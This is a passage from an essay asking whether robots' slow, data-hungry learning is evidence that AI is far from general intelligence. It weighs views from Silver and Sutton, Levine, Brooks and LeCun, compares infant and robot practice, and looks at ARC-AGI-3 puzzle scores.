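Silver and Sutton expect practice to matter far more than it has in robotics so far. They argue that an agent trained to imitate people, or to please human raters, can't discover strategies that those people don't appreciate. In their view, agents' own experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems.

Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, or 1,000 for every human one, with the help of a program that checks proofs. The laundry robots had roughly the opposite balance, with at least 300 hours of demonstrations in pretraining for every hour of T-shirt practice. Proofs and hours are different units, but the contrast is so large that we can't tell from the robot results what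 practice would achieve if it made up most of the training.

More practice may still help robots less than hoped, because AlphaProof's checker determines exactly whether each proof is correct, while a robot may be rewarded for opening the wrong drawer. Silver and Sutton reply that the world offers many measurable results, such as cost, error rates and energy use. They suggest a learned reward that combines several of these according to the user's goal and adjusts when the user is dissatisfied. For a laundry robot, one such result could be the number of shirts the owner refolds.

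A person can also supply such a signal. Silver and Sutton distinguish a rater who judges a plan in advance from someone who reports its results, such as a user who says how a cake tasted. The people who inspected the T-shirts judged finished folds, so their verdicts didn't prevent the robots from finding a faster way to fold.

Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning, including OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand, didn't progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They think the ability to act in the real world will let agents do this, but their essay contains no robot experiment that shows it. Silver has since started a company to train agents without pretraining or human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is a partner in the company, and its account describes the company's aim but reports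 no results with robots.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, would start from human data instead. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he said that learning from experience takes far too long unless the learner already knows something about the task. He compared it to a child learning to write. A simple calculation supports his view for physical robots. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, a robot arm would take about 18 months to succeed once. A theorem-proving program can make a million attempts much faster.

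In most results so far, therefore, practice hasn't extended a robot's skill far. This is only weak evidence that it won't in future, because most robots have practised little and started from policies that people had already trained.

### What can a clumsy robot tell us?

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He attributed it to evolution, which had about a billion years to refine movement and perception, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Many roboticists still see the pattern. In *Physical Learning for Robotics*, Posa (2025) writes that robots can't match a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between robots and other AI is widening.

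*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* challenges the evidence for the paradox because nobody has taken a fair sample of tasks and compared their difficulty for people and machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, because tasks that are easy for both seem trivial and tasks that are hard for both see little progress. Suppose there were 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Difficulty for people would be unrelated to difficulty for machines. But anyone who looked only at the 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other would find that tasks easy for people were always hard for machines, and vice versa.

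A weaker version of the paradox avoids this objection. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, says that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. If Erdil is right, a robot's trouble handling a shirt is little evidence of how well an AI system could do legal work or mathematics.

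The weaker version addresses the objection that robots drop cups, but not the objection that they learn slowly. A clumsy robot that learned each new task in ten minutes would satisfy much of Chollet's definition, but a robot that needed 10,000 hours of data per task would not, however well it moved.

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) interprets the paradox as a statement about scarce data. People don't write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words, so a model trained on web text can't learn it. This interpretation fits Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap and implies that robots will improve as the recordings accumulate.

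Chollet could reply that filling the gap with recordings is what he means by buying skill. The company says it wants a base of data varied enough that each new task takes little extra data, rather than a recording of every behaviour a robot might need. That is a claim about learning efficiency, and one way to test it is to let people outside the company choose the tasks.

### Brooks, touch and the Robot Olympics

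In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that recordings of movement are the wrong kind of data. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Most humanoid companies train their robots on video or teleoperation, which record little or nothing of what those receptors sense.

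He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took four times as long, but still lit the match using sight and the feeling in the rest of her hand. The experiment shows that fingertip touch makes the task much easier for someone who learned with it, but not whether a machine could learn the task without it.

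Brooks also argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models rely on engineers first preparing the data in ways suited to human senses and language, even though they seem to learn everything from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, image networks look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, and language models break text into tokens. People developed much of this technology to send speech, images and writing over a distance. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so Brooks thinks dexterity won't come from collecting more video. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

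Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had proposed everyday challenges for humanoids, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and hanging a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence tried them three months after Brooks's essay, using fewer than nine hours of new data for most tasks. Its robots weren't humanoids and had simple grippers. They completed the hardest task in three of the five categories and the second-hardest in the other two. They couldn't turn the shirt sleeve because the gripper didn't fit inside it, and they could peel an orange only with a tool.

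On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the steps. An ordinary vision-language model that the company trained on the same tasks, without the robot pretraining, never succeeded and completed an average of 9% of the steps. Broad robot data clearly made new tasks easier to learn, as the company had claimed. The robots also did more without humanlike fingertips than a reader of Brooks's essay might expect. But the company tested its own robots, and a robot that fails about half the time doesn't contradict a forecast about profitable humanoids.

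The results also support the sceptic's claim about where skill comes from. Each task needed hours of new demonstrations, whereas a person with the key can work out how to open an unfamiliar lock in a few seconds. The company did not use practice to improve the policies.

Levine is nevertheless much more optimistic than Brooks. He told Patel that five years was a good median estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself, which would mean about 2030. He argues partly that models start to combine familiar behaviour in new ways once their training is varied enough. One laundry robot picked up two shirts by accident and put the second back in the bin, and another stood a fallen shopping bag upright. The company hadn't asked anyone to record these corrections, though Levine assumed that somebody had picked up a bag at some point. The robots were probably remixing familiar behaviour,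 as π0.7 did with the air fryer.

He also said that nobody knows how much robot data is enough, and that his company's dataset was between a tenth and a hundredth the size of those used to train models on text and images. He prefers to ask how much data a robot needs before it can do useful work, because it can then collect more while working. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), he similarly argued that progress depends on collecting the right real-world data and learning from it efficiently.

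Holson has since published a second list of tasks, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, where robots must help a person carry a coffee table through a door, take a bag of rubbish down some steps to the kerb, and get into a car and fasten the seat belt. Two grippers on a table can't do these tasks, which need a whole body and, in some cases, a long sequence of actions. Much of what Brooks describes is a shortage of sensors, hands and suitable recordings. This can delay useful robots for years, but it doesn't show that the learning methods are far from general intelligence.

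### Do robots need a different kind of model?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks the learning methods are the problem. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he observed that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He attributes this to a world model that the teenager has built over years of watching and acting, and can use to predict what would happen if the car left the road. His proposed system would learn such a model mainly by observation and use it to plan. It would predict an abstract description of the scene, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still doesn't consider large language models a viable route to human-level intelligence.

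V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, is a partial test of his approach. It needed very little robot data to control unfamiliar arms. But it planned slowly, and its successor performed poorly at placing objects in a later benchmark, so these results don't yet show that LeCun's approach learns new skills more efficiently than a VLA.

Levine agrees that predicting everything in a video is a poor way to learn. A camera pointed out of a window records clouds, water and pedestrians, and a model could use all its capacity to predict the clouds. Text avoids this problem because people write about what matters to them. Levine expects a robot's task to focus the model in a similar way, so he would add robot data to a model trained on text and images. LeCun would instead change what the model learns to predict.

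If LeCun is right, better robots would need a different kind of model and not just more data or practice, which is the step missing from the sceptic's argument. The evidence doesn't settle whether he is right. VLAs inherit useful knowledge from text and images, as π0.5 did with unfamiliar objects, but they need far more training on robot data than LeCun's teenager needs in driving lessons, though the teenager has about 17 years of experience before the first lesson.

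### Does an infant learn faster than a robot?

Infants practise walking a great deal. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, recorded children between 12 and 19 months old during free play and found that they averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At six hours of such activity a day, a child would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times a day, or about 426,000 steps and 3,000 falls a month.

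Smith and colleagues' A1 robot learned to walk in 20 minutes. No child learns that quickly, and an infant takes about 790 steps in that time at the average rate. But the A1 only had to walk forward, on four legs and with a good deal of help from engineers. The children in the study chose where to go, constantly stopped and started, and followed winding paths, all while their bodies were still growing.

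Other comparisons give different ratios. The A1 policy for many kinds of terrain used about four and a half months of continuous simulated experience. An infant who practised six hours a day would need about 18 months to get as much. OpenAI's robot hand had about 13,000 years of simulated practice, over 400 times as long as a 30-year-old has lived. Depending on the example, robots need less practice than people, about the same amount or far more, so no single ratio describes the gap.

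Counting from birth also leaves out what infants inherit. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to innate brain structure rather than clever learning algorithms. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and a full list of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 600,000 times as much. Zador concludes that the genome instead encodes rules for wiring the brain, which evolution has refined over many generations. An infant learning to walk therefore relies heavily on this inherited wiring as well as on practice.

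A pretrained robot doesn't start from nothing either. If each of π0.7's 5 billion parameters takes 16 bits, the model takes up 80 billion bits, about 13 times the size of the human genome. This compares storage space rather than useful knowledge, since much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain and many parameters may be redundant. Still, it makes little sense to count the robot's pretraining but not what the infant inherits.

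The two starting points arose differently. Evolution had no demonstrations of walking to copy, whereas people recorded most of what a VLA learns from. This difference matters to whether a process without teachers can produce general intelligence, and evolution shows that one can, given enough time. It matters less when comparing an infant with a robot, because neither produced its own starting point.

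A fairer test would give a person and a robot a task that neither evolution nor pretraining prepared them for, and measure how much more help each needs. The closest example is the shirt-folding test on the large UR5e arms, in which π0.7 adapted about as well as experienced teleoperators. With Holson's key, the robot needed hours of demonstrations for something most adults could do straight away, though adults have used many keys before. So the gap looks small when a task closely resembles earlier ones and large when it requires a new skill.

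### Are robots the right evidence?

Some definitions of AGI don't require any physical skill. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses one that requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system could meet that standard without being able to fold a shirt, so slow progress with robots would not be evidence that AI is far from meeting it.

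Another popular definition of general intelligence is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. Robots matter more under this definition, because many jobs involve handling things. But ARC Prize rejects it as a measure of intelligence, since developers could meet it by giving a system enough separate skills. Under ARC Prize's own definition, robots matter only as one way to observe how efficiently a system learns, which is easier to observe elsewhere.

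ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles built for this purpose. The system receives no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs to reach the goal, compared with people. Human testers solved every puzzle. At the launch in March 2026, the best general model scored about 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

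The September figure of 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model and is therefore better for comparing them. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, which shows how much the surrounding software can contribute. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

These scores are the most direct evidence against the sceptic's conclusion, at least as a conclusion about AI in general. Nobody shows the model how to solve the puzzles, yet it works out their unfamiliar rules. The scores also show that it is risky to infer distance from a low score. In March, 0.5% looked very far from human performance, but six months later the best model had covered more than half of that distance.

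But puzzles lack most of what makes physical learning hard. The model chooses from a short list of moves, a program determines exactly what each one does, and a failed attempt leaves no dropped object to pick up. The model's parameters also don't change while it plays. Unless it saves notes, it loses what it worked out when the session ends, so Han and colleagues would call this adaptation within a task. Developers can also train models on many similar games, so Chollet's warning about skill gained through extensive training applies to his own kind of test too.

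### When a general model directs the robot

The sceptic's argument is strongest for a trained policy working alone. It weakens when a general model writes code, plans or chooses what to practise, because that model adds abilities the policy lacks.

| Claim | Policy alone | General model directing the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the skill comes from people | True for household tasks; less so for walking learned in simulation | True, but much of it comes from human text and code rather than demonstrations |
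| Practice doesn't extend the skill far | Mostly true so far, with some new recoveries and movements | Less true, since code can command movements that the policy would almost never try |
| A new task needs new human help | Usually true; π0.7 did some short tasks without new recordings | Partly true; people still supply tools, checks and safety limits |
| The system is far from general intelligence | Reasonable if the definition requires broad, efficient learning | Doesn't follow from the evidence about policies |

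ENPIRE's agents chose and tested training methods that nobody had selected for them, though people had approved the success check. Such a system may not have the same limits as the robot policy it trains. A general model's high puzzle score also doesn't show that it can control a physical machine. Han and colleagues don't combine autonomy, physical embodiment and recursive improvement into one score, because a highly autonomous system in simulation may face none of the difficulties that a robot faces in the real world, even with human help.

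These abilities are uneven even within GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the puzzles and 22.5% when it directed a robot in the RoboDojo benchmark. The two tests use different scales, so the gap doesn't measure how much intelligence is missing. With the real Rubik's Cube, the model kept notes and improved from one attempt to the next. That looks much more like a person learning a skill than anything a frozen policy does, though the model stayed very slow and needed a person's help.
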